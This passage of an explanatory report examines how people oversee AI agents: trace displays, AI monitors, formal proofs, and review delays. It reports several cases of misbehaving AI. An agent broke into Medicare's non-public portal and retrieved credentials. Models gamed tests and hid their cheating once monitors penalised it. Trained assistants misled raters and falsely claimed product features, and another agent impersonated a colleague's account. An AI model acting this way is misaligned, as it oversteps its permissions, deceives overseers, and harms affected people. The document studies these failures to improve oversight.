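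Suh and colleagues had 14 researchers review two runs on topics they chose, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary workspace with a chat log and a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items. The median rating for understanding what the agent had decided was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the ordinary workspace. Participants also rated the workload lower with Atlas, at 8.8 compared with 12.0 on a scale up to 20.

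The chat log contained the same abandoned directions as the tree, but people struggled to find them in the log. This suggests that the tree's layout made them easier to find. Eight participants treated the abandoned directions as ideas for further work.

However, all of these results are the participants' own ratings. Suh and colleagues state that these ratings don't establish that people check work more accurately with Atlas. The Microsoft study is a reason to take that warning seriously, because its participants felt more confident without catching more errors. Some participants in the Atlas study found the two workspaces equally useful for judging whether the findings answered the research question.

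Finding a fact can be enough when one step exposes the error. One of the six participants who went on to use Atlas for about a week had understood from a chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Finding the sample of 20 may not be enough, because a reviewer can see the number without knowing that it should be 2,000.

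A display that only speeds up searching can still let a reviewer check more outputs, but the increase is smaller than AgentGUI's headline 38% saving in search time. If searching takes half of her time, that saving would let her check about 1.2 times as many. Her detection rate would stay the same unless she used some of the saved time to look more closely.

### Letting an AI monitor choose what to show

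In all of these displays, the reviewer has to decide which steps to open. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, give that job to an AI monitor. Their method, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, prepares the trace for the monitor:

1. A program divides the trace into small units, such as a paragraph of the agent's text or a tool call with its result. Each unit gets an identifier.
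2. It groups related units into *behaviours*. Each one links something the user asked for to the agent's actions and its response.
3. It groups the behaviours by task, links related tasks and marks the most recent one as current.
4. The monitor reads this graph and names the decision that the user most needs to confirm. It has to cite one or two units as evidence.

The first three steps build the graph using fixed rules and no AI model. Only the monitor, in the fourth step, picks out the important decisions. It is instructed to look for a specific choice that has real consequences and that the user hasn't approved. Approving a general goal doesn't count as approving every choice the agent makes in pursuing it.

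Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentMonBench to test the method. One part uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. In one, the agent's clean-up of a session risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. The monitor gets only the part of the session before the objection and has to identify the decision that prompted it.

Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, served as monitors. From the raw trace, they cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions, depending on the model. With the graph, they did so in 37% to 61%, and every model improved by 3 to 12 percentage points. Two AI judges also scored how well each monitor described the decision, from 0 to 1. The best score was 0.51 from the raw trace and 0.52 with the graph, so the graph helped the monitors find evidence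 more than it helped the best of them explain what was at stake.

AI monitors also have trouble with long traces. Averaged over three of the models, the share of sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of the raw traces to 42% for the longest third. The graph raised the share for the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

In another part of the benchmark, which resembles a test with silent defects, the researchers changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 software projects and confirmed that the existing tests still passed. Monitors had to identify the changes. With the graph, their average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.73, but the instructions specified that there were exactly five changes to find.

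All of these figures measure AI monitors, and the benchmark doesn't test whether human reviewers catch more errors when they see the monitor's findings. Two people checked the reference answers and agreed on 93 of the 100 sessions, but this isn't a human detection rate because they had read the user's objection. The researchers also added their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In one, the method revealed that a model's evaluation data had ended up in its training set. These tasks show how a warning might reach a user, but they don't measure how often that would happen.

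A monitor of this kind is a critic, and a reviewer who looks only at what it flags can't catch the problems it misses. With the best monitors in this test, she would see a correct piece of evidence in 61% of the sessions and would still have to recognise the problem.

That figure could be too high or too low for real use. It could be too high because the monitors were told that every session contained an important decision, so they never had to stay silent, and false alarms didn't count against them. It could be too low because the models ran with reasoning switched off or set to a low level, and might have done better with more. The 100 decisions are also all ones that users noticed and objected to, so they exclude decisions that nobody noticed, including the escaped errors.

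### The agent's stated reasons

Every display described here relies partly on text the model wrote. The software records the tool calls, their results and the screenshots, but the model writes the reasoning and progress reports. Citing research from 2023 and 2024, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that an AI's explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning it may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

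Suppose an agent books a hotel and writes that it chose the one with the best reviews. It may have favoured the first hotel on the page, which also happened to have good reviews. A person checking the agent's work would find the reason sensible and the reviews good. She could not tell from the trace that the agent would have booked a worse hotel if the website had listed it first.

When Atlas shows why an agent ruled out a direction, it shows the reason the agent gave, which may not be the real cause. A better layout can't solve this problem. Two participants in the week-long trial wanted more detail about the reasoning behind such decisions. More detail would give them more to question, but it might not bring them any closer to the real cause.

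A reviewer can still use the agent's text to decide what to check. If the agent says the cart contains three items, she can look at a screenshot of the cart. A claim about why the agent did something is harder to test, because one run shows only one outcome. She could run the task again with the hotels in a different order and see whether the agent's choice changes. That takes longer than reading the explanation, so it makes sense mainly when the agent will make the same kind of decision many times.

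## Tests and proofs that replace reading

A person who reads a trace, a summary or a critic's list still has to judge outputs one at a time. With a machine check, the reviewer instead reads a short statement of the requirements every acceptable output must meet, and a program checks each output against it.

Checking one statement instead of many outputs can save a great deal of time. If a statement takes an hour to check and applies to 1,000 outputs that would each take 4 minutes to read, that hour replaces almost 67 hours of reading. If 5% of the outputs are faulty and the machine catches 80% of those, it misses 10 per 1,000 outputs, while a reviewer who reads everything and catches 70% misses 15. But a mistake in the statement can let the same error through in all 1,000 outputs. The saving also shrinks if every output needs its own statement, because the reviewer then has to read a new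 one each time.

### One function, three kinds of check

Suppose an AI writes a function that splits a restaurant bill among a number of people, to the nearest penny.

The simplest check is a *unit test*, which gives the function one input and compares the result with an answer that someone worked out beforehand. For example, a £10 bill split among four people should come to £2.50 each. A faulty version that rounds each share passes this test, but it splits £1 among three people into shares of 33p, which add up to only 99p.

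*Property-based tests* run code on generated inputs and don't need the correct answers in advance. The programmer states a property that must hold for any bill, such as "the shares add up to the total". A program then generates 1,000 bills of up to £1,000, with two to ten people each, and checks the property on every one. The rounding version fails almost at once. By the 3/*n* rule for random audits, 1,000 passes in a row indicate that at most about 0.3% of bills of this kind break the property, but they are no evidence about other kinds. For example, if the function stores amounts as 32-bit numbers, it goes wrong above £21,474,836.47, and none of the generated bills is that large.

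A *formal proof* covers every possible bill. Let the bill be *T* pence and the number of people *n*. Whole-number division gives each person *b* pence and leaves a remainder of *r* pence, so *T* = *n* × *b* + *r*. The function charges *r* people one penny extra, and together they all pay

*r* × (*b* + 1) + (*n* − *r*) × *b* = *n* × *b* + *r* = *T*

Splitting £1 three ways gives *b* = 33 and *r* = 1, so the shares are 34p, 33p and 33p. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, includes a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so the reviewer can skip the proof, however long it is, and read only the statement it proves.

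| Version of the function | Unit test (£10 among four) | 1,000 generated bills (shares add up) | Proof that shares always add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds each share | Passes | Fails | Impossible |
| Correct up to £21.5 million | Passes | Passes | Impossible |
| Charges everything to the first person | Fails | Passes | Possible |
| Correct | Passes | Passes | Possible |

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

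The third version in the table satisfies the stated property for every bill, but it is useless. The unit test catches it because the expected answer, £2.50 each, contains a requirement that the stated property omits.

The obvious fix is to also require that no two shares differ by more than a penny. But a function could still ignore the number of people and return the whole bill as a single share, which equals the total and has no other share to differ from. The statement must therefore also require one share per person. Together, the three conditions determine the shares, except for who pays the odd pennies. No proof can show whether the bill should have been split equally when one person had only a coffee.

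The reviewer has to decide whether the proved statement means what she intended and covers everything that matters. She also has to catch subtler problems. For example, a theorem about bills shared by fewer than zero people is true of any function, because no such bills exist. A proof that assumes numbers of unlimited size doesn't apply to a program that stores them in 32 bits.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) came close to measuring how often people notice a wrong formal statement. They asked 62 people whether sets of formal rules would keep an agent in a capture-the-flag game out of harm and let it complete its task. On average, people were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve the rules, so they did better on valid sets than on invalid ones, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. These were rules for a game, and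 other notations may be easier to read, but the result suggests that we shouldn't assume a short statement is easy to check. Programmers show a similar tendency to approve code with silent defects.

One way to test the statement is to write several deliberately wrong versions of the function, such as the one that charges the first person for everything, and run the check on them. If a wrong version passes, the statement is too weak. Nobody has to spot a missing condition by reading the statement, but the method only covers the mistakes that somebody thought to include. Ordinary tests often have such gaps, and the monitoring benchmark described earlier relied on them.

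### Code that passes its tests but wouldn't be accepted

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measures the gap between passing tests and being acceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, took code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from public software projects. The benchmark accepts a change if it passes a set of tests. METR asked four *maintainers*, the people who decide what goes into a project, whether they would accept the changes too. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for three projects and 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted, without knowing which were which.

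Five AI models had attempted 95 tasks each, and 265 of the 475 attempts passed the tests. The published averages imply that maintainers would have accepted only about 37% of those 265. But they would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore counts 68% as 100%, which raises the 37% to about 55%, and concludes that maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed.

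Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests could in principle catch. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Readability is harder to test, and a benchmark that checks only behaviour doesn't measure it. The stricter Django tests described earlier rejected 16.7% of the fixes that had passed the ordinary tests. The models and projects differ, but this suggests that stricter tests alone would close only part of METR's gap.

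The tests still saved a lot of reading by rejecting 210 attempts. When maintainers looked at 31 of the rejected changes, from 27 issues, they found a valid one for only one issue. A maintainer still has to read the changes that pass, but those are only a little over half of the total, and she loses few good changes by skipping the rest. Tests can be too strict in other cases. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that projects write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently.

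METR's result may overstate the gap for current agents. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after feedback. The maintainers also lacked the automatic tools they normally use, although METR told them which changes had passed the tests. An earlier METR study found a similar problem, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than test scores across the five models, but the difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the gap is growing.

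### Seven hundred manuscripts

Machine checking now faces its largest public trial in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased AI model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. An average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, and referees can't read manuscripts nearly as fast as the model can produce them.

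Lean proofs are supposed to let people rely on results they haven't checked by reading. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, notes that until very recently these proofs were excruciatingly tedious to produce. AI has changed that. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. By OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes on his blog, its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof, and translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17.

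Only about 42% of the main results in the new manuscripts came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. Some did, and the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction on which the other two relied. A proof checker would catch a wrong sign that a human reader can miss.

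OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the actual error rate is unknown because nobody had carefully read most of the rest. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Either way, the checking came after publication.

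Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but more than half lack Lean proofs, and he worries about errors in those. Others can't follow the papers at all. In Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. A Lean proof could show him that the theorem is true, but it wouldn't help him understand why.

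Where there is a Lean proof, an outside checker still has three things to do:

1. Compile the proof in a clean environment.
2. Confirm that it adds no unproved assumptions and doesn't use "sorry", a keyword that lets the author leave a gap.
3. Read the formal statement, with the definitions behind it, and confirm that it matches the claimed theorem.

A program can do most of the first two checks, but the third takes someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean. That person must also repeat it for each theorem, whereas the bill-splitting statement covers any number of bills. Even for Navier–Stokes, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports finding no announcement by 20 September that anyone outside OpenAI had completed these checks.

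### When the paper and the proof differ

A Lean proof that accompanies a paper can be valid even when the paper's own proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They wrote a false proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to turn the argument into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof of the statement. Anyone who heard only that the Lean version had compiled would think that the written proof had passed the check.

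This happens because the AI keeps revising its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the theorem. If the written argument contains an error, the AI can succeed only by fixing the error or finding a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the code differ in both a bound and the method of proving it. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong, but a mathematician who uses the four-derivative version of the lemma is relying on something that the Lean result doesn't establish.

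Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A valid Lean proof of the right statement is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a reader who wants to learn from the paper or build on its lemmas has to check the paper itself. Translating the Lean proof into English doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody then has to check the translation.

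Proofs can replace more of the reading in software than in mathematics, provided they cover the code that will run. A misleading comment beside a proven function can confuse a programmer, but it doesn't change what the function does. In mathematics, the written explanation is a large part of what people want.

### Training an AI to be easier to check

Most outputs have no formal statement, so developers have also tried to train AI systems to write answers that people can check more easily. This training could instead teach the systems to write answers that only look right.

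*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a standard training method in which an AI learns to produce answers that people are likely to approve. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After training, the AI was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 on programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed every test the judges had written. The judges' use of tests was sensible, but the training favoured programs whose faults those tests would miss.

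In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to reward checkability more directly, using school-level maths problems with known answers. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, learns to judge them. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds the verifier learns to reject the sneaky solutions, so the helpful prover has to write solutions that pass a stricter check.

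People working under a time limit also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, whereas training a model only for correct answers made its solutions harder to judge. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, and people got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The method therefore makes an AI's honest work easier to check, but it also produces a version that is better at deceiving people. It also needs problems with known answers.

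Models can also learn to cheat when machine checks, rather than people, determine the reward. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained on programming tasks graded by tests. The model sometimes learned to make the program exit before the tests could fail, or to skip the tests, instead of solving the task. Another AI could often detect this by reading the model's reasoning. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed the cheating, the model kept cheating but eventually stopped mentioning it.

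A proof checker like Lean's is much harder to cheat than a set of tests, but an AI that writes both the formal statement and the proof can still succeed by making the statement easier to prove. So a person, or at least a separate process that isn't rewarded when the proof succeeds, needs to finalize the statement before the AI starts work.

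## How delay weakens human oversight

People can agree on a formal requirement before an AI starts work, but few outputs have one. A person judges most outputs after the AI has acted, sometimes long after. A detection rate doesn't measure this delay, because an error counts as caught whether the reviewer finds it within a minute or after two months.

Three kinds of delay matter. The *review delay* runs from the AI's action until a person looks at it. The *queue time* runs from an output's arrival in a review queue until the reviewer decides on it. The *feedback delay* runs from that decision until the reviewer learns whether it was right. Review delay and queue time overlap when outputs go straight into a queue, but review delay can also be long without a queue, because nobody planned to look.

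### A breach that took 88 days to close

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it got into the non-public part of a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's account, reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files and credentials, but did not retrieve individual patient records.

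The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 29 |
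| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and take the portal offline | 4 |

Most of the 88 days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew about the breach. The company found it while reviewing older runs, which it did only because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July. The run that caused the breach had ended long before, so the agent did no further damage. But the vulnerability stayed open to anyone else who found it, and Services Australia had no reason to fix it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

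Kwon said OpenAI waited the next 29 days because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. The wait didn't produce a complete account. The email of 10 September said the review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the statement OpenAI published on 28 September lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) also reports that Kwon told the hearing the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information".

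Searching old records is also expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day on AI models that search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The company now monitors models during training, with an alarm for unauthorised use of the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said this monitoring helped OpenAI alert the government of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours, whereas the Medicare email took 83 days. The faster alert is a single case, described by the company itself.

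### What an agent does before anyone looks

An agent that keeps running after a mistake can build more work on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces how this happened in 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of AI agents answering research questions. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was another 67% of the run. In a 100-step run with those values, the error would occur at step 18 and become visible at step 85. A reviewer who sees only the end would then have to search back through 67 steps, any of which may depend on the error.

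In one run, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A person who checked at almost any point could have stopped it. By the end, the agent had done none of the work and the account still had the wrong name.

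The agents themselves rarely stopped such errors. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. These figures make agents look worse than they are, because the sample leaves out every run in which an agent corrected itself and succeeded. An AI model also annotated the runs, and its judgements differ from those of the people who had labelled the same data, partly because it marked where the error originated and they marked the decisive step. In 37 of 88 runs, it placed the origin before that step.

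Restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't recall emails it has already sent.

Meanwhile, the reviewer loses track of the task. She may forget which sources she wanted the agent to avoid, or why a particular step mattered. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this to *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means. They argue that people who hand work to agents go from active participants to passive recipients of information, which leaves them badly prepared to step in. They cite research in which developers became so distant from AI-written code that they struggled to find and fix even simple problems. Their paper is an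 argument based on other people's studies, and it doesn't estimate how quickly a reviewer loses this awareness.

### Reviewing during a run or after it

If errors enter early, that is a reason to review the work while it is happening. But a live reviewer has less information than someone reviewing a finished run, because she can't see how the run will end. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compared live and after-the-fact review of the same runs, using AI models as the reviewers.

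The agents worked in a simulated online shop, where they handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. In the review afterwards, a model read a complete failed run, knew it had failed, and chose one step to replace with a better one. In the live review, a model followed a run and saw each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before it took effect. It could replace one action per run. It didn't know whether the run would fail, and the researchers mixed 25 successful runs in with the 62 failures.

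To score a correction, the researchers restored the simulation to the moment before the chosen step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They did the same with the agent's own action, to allow for runs that would have recovered anyway. The score is

causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

If four of five attempts succeed with the replacement and none without it, the correction scores 80 percentage points. Live reviewers also lost 5 points each time they intervened, which discouraged needless interruptions.

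The highest-scoring of 13 models gained 51.3 points when it reviewed failed runs afterwards. When the researchers made a strong model correct the last step instead of a step it chose, its score fell by 17.1 points. This is direct evidence that a late correction repairs less, since mistaken refunds and emails may already have gone out.

Models that were good at explaining failures weren't necessarily good at preventing them. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at reviewing finished runs but the weakest of the five models tested live, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. One of the two best live reviewers was a small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. People may not show the same pattern, but an organisation that chooses live supervisors by testing them on finished runs may be measuring the wrong skill.

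The scores for reviewing afterwards also depend on being able to undo events. In the simulation, a diagnosis at the end of a run can be used to go back and prevent a refund. In a real shop, the customer already has the money, so the same diagnosis mainly helps with the next run.

There is less evidence about people. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how users oversee AI systems in real settings. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps with confirming it only at the end, which is how most current agents operate. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, users preferred the intermediate checks because one early error can otherwise spread and force a restart. Their preference doesn't show that they caught more errors. *Let the Agent Do It?* also surveyed software practitioners,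 and only 30.8% said they reviewed changes step by step.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that live review protected people from *dark patterns*, website designs that steer visitors into choices they don't want. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when they supervised an agent. They avoided the tricks mainly by being cautious, often ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which prevents harm but leaves the work undone.

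Watching the agent was also difficult. Eight participants described switching between the browser and the agent's written plan beside it, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent made a choice. Live review cuts the delay to seconds but gives the reviewer equally little time to judge each action.

An agent that pauses before important actions gives the reviewer as long as she needs to check them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that irreversible actions require this kind of intervention because review afterwards comes too late. To keep the pauses from holding up everything else, the system should stop only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. For example, while a refund awaits approval, the agent also has to hold the email that confirms the amount, but it can carry on with other customers. Too many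 pauses would bring back approval fatigue, so the agent should pause only where a mistake would be hard to undo.

### Why queues grow so suddenly

Pausing an agent or holding an output is safe only if somebody gets round to reviewing it. A standard model from queueing theory shows how long that takes. Outputs arrive at random, at an average rate of *a* per hour, and one reviewer completes *m* reviews per hour while she has work to do. The average time from an output's arrival to the decision, including the review itself, is

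mean time = 1 / (*m* − *a*) hours

Suppose an average of *L* outputs are in the system when a new one arrives, including the one the reviewer is reading. She needs 1/*m* hours for each of them and for the new one, so the new output spends a mean time of *T* = (*L* + 1)/*m* in the system. The average number in the system also equals the arrival rate multiplied by this mean time, so *L* = *a* × *T*. Substituting this into the first equation gives the formula *T* = 1/(*m* − *a*).

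In the table, the reviewer completes 15 reviews an hour without a tool, as in the opening example. The other columns show a tool that makes her about 3% faster and one that lets her complete 20 an hour.

| Outputs arriving per hour | 15 reviews per hour | 15.5 reviews per hour | 20 reviews per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 minutes | 17 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 14 | 1 hour | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
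| 14.5 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 11 minutes |

A review takes only 4 minutes without a tool, so nearly all of the two hours is waiting. The wait depends on the reviewer's spare capacity. When 14.5 outputs arrive each hour, she can work off a backlog at only half an output per hour. If a tool lets her review another half an output per hour, she clears the backlog twice as fast and the average time halves. When 12 arrive each hour, she can already review three more than that, so the same improvement saves only about three minutes.

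Slight slowdowns matter just as much. If a tool adds ten seconds to each 4-minute review, she completes 14.4 an hour while 14.5 arrive, so the queue keeps growing. The quotes in the fact-checking experiment made people more accurate but slower, and a busy team that adopted a similar tool could have a backlog that never clears.

Some waits are much longer than the average. If she reviews outputs in the order they arrive and 14 come in each hour, about 5% take more than three hours. Reviewing the most urgent outputs first doesn't change the average in this model, as long as urgent ones take no longer to review. But it can shift the longest waits from agents that are still acting to drafts that nobody needs yet.

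The model assumes that outputs arrive independently, that the average rates stay constant, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the two-hour delay would fall to about 62 minutes. If a dozen agents finished overnight and delivered their work at nine in the morning, the delay would be longer than the formula gives. The two-hour figure is also a long-run average. A reviewer who starts with an empty queue could take weeks to reach it, so a short trial can make the workload look manageable.

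Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that she reads just as carefully when the queue is long. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 42.1% of survey respondents said they sometimes cut back or skipped reviewing an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. One interviewee described almost abandoning review under pressure to deliver. Reviewing less shortens the queue but lets more errors through, and a manager who tracks only waiting times would see the shorter waits but miss the errors.

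### Learning from results that arrive late

A reviewer needs to know how her earlier decisions turned out in order to improve. In *Dynamic Decision Making*, Brehmer and Allard (1991) had people play a fire chief in a computer simulation, sending crews to forest fires based on reports about the fires and the crews. Participants controlled the fires much worse when the reports arrived late. They could have compensated for the delay by letting the crews act more on their own judgement, but they didn't.

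In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), Sterman studied a game about supplying beer. Four players, from the retailer back to the factory, each decided every week how much to order, and orders and deliveries took weeks to arrive. Customer demand rose once, from four cases a week to eight, and stayed there. The players' orders swung far above and below what they needed, and their teams' costs averaged about ten times the achievable minimum. Sterman found that players paid too little attention to the beer they had ordered but not yet received. Many blamed erratic customer demand for the swings, which the players' own orders had caused.

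Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, gave individuals a simpler stock-management task, so teammates could not be the cause of poor results. They varied the length of the delay and the strength of each decision's side effects. People fell further short of the best possible performance as either increased, and in the hardest versions many would have done better by leaving the system alone.

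These experiments suggest that knowing about a delay isn't enough to make people allow for it, since players in the beer game could see the delays on the board. The results don't predict how much a delay would lower a reviewer's detection rate, because participants steered a system in which one decision affects the next, while a reviewer mostly judges separate outputs.

Those players also eventually saw all of their results, but a reviewer often doesn't. The author of a sound output may complain if she rejects it, but she may hear nothing after accepting a faulty one. Suppose she reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty, and catches 35. If she later learns of only three of her 15 misses, she would estimate her detection rate at 92% (35 of 38), when it is really 70% (35 of 50).

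A reviewer who hears about only some of her misses may not notice that a tool has made her less accurate. If a new display lowers her detection rate to 50%, she catches 25 of 50 faulty outputs and hears about 5 of the 25 she misses. Her estimate of her detection rate falls only to 83%, and she may blame the drop on a bad month. Delay makes this worse, because she keeps working before she learns of her mistakes. If each miss takes eight weeks to surface, as the Medicare breach did, a reviewer who checks 120 outputs a day will check 4,800 more before she learns about the first one she missed.

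Quick feedback may help a reviewer find errors without correcting her confidence. When Dissanayake and colleagues showed people how their code had done after a first round of tasks, those people repaired many more silent defects in later rounds, but their confidence in their work didn't change. An organisation therefore shouldn't rely on feedback alone to make reviewers' confidence a useful sign of their accuracy. Planted errors can shorten the feedback delay to seconds, and random audits can shorten it to a day or so. Recording who approved each output helps feedback reach that person when an error surfaces later.

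### Late ratings in training

Delayed feedback can also mislead the AI. In *reinforcement learning*, an AI learns to repeat actions that earn rewards, and people can supply some of those rewards by rating its actions. If the ratings come late, the training program may credit them to the wrong action.

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) studied delayed feedback at a time when AI systems trained on feedback mostly learned to play simple games. The agent moved through a small maze while a simulated observer gave it +1 for a step towards the goal and −1 for any other step. In the version with delays, 30% of the ratings arrived on time, 60% came one step late and 10% came two steps late. An agent that stepped away from the goal and then turned back could therefore receive the −1 just as it corrected its mistake.

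The simplest training method credited each of the observer's ratings to the agent's latest action. When ratings arrived without delay, an agent trained this way learned faster than one that received no ratings, but when they were delayed, the two did about equally well. Arakawa and colleagues warn that ignoring the delay can even make the ratings harmful.

Their own method spread each rating over several recent actions and learned separately from the reward for reaching the goal. This worked even though the program wrongly assumed that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally common. A training program can apparently tolerate late ratings if it allows for some delay, even if its model of the delays is inexact.

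A company can now store each answer with an identifier, so a rating that arrives weeks later can still be matched to the right answer. But if a person rates only the final result of a 100-step agent run, the training program has to work out which steps deserve credit or blame. If the error occurred at step 18, a bad final rating also counts against dozens of sensible steps. Finding the faulty step, as the reviewers in ReplayRCA had to do, would give a more useful signal, but it takes more work than rating the result.

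### Judging after the consequences are visible

Delay can also help, because some errors are easier to recognise later. A customer who asks an AI shopping assistant for a television with a particular feature can't tell from a confident answer whether the recommended one has it, but she finds out after she buys it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this gap can corrupt training. People who rate an answer immediately are partly rating what they expect to happen, and the AI can influence that expectation. In their shopping experiments, training on immediate ratings raised the assistant's ratings but left customers with less suitable products. The assistant learned to gloss over missing features or claim that a product had them. This resembles the earlier finding that training on people's approval made an AI more convincing but no more accurate.

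The remedy is to ask for the rating later, with *hindsight*. Waiting for real consequences could take months, so the researchers simulated them:

1. The assistant answers the customer's question.
2. A model plays out what could happen next, such as the customer buying the television and finding that it lacks the feature.
3. The evaluator sees this outcome and only then rates the answer.
4. Training rewards the answers that still look good.

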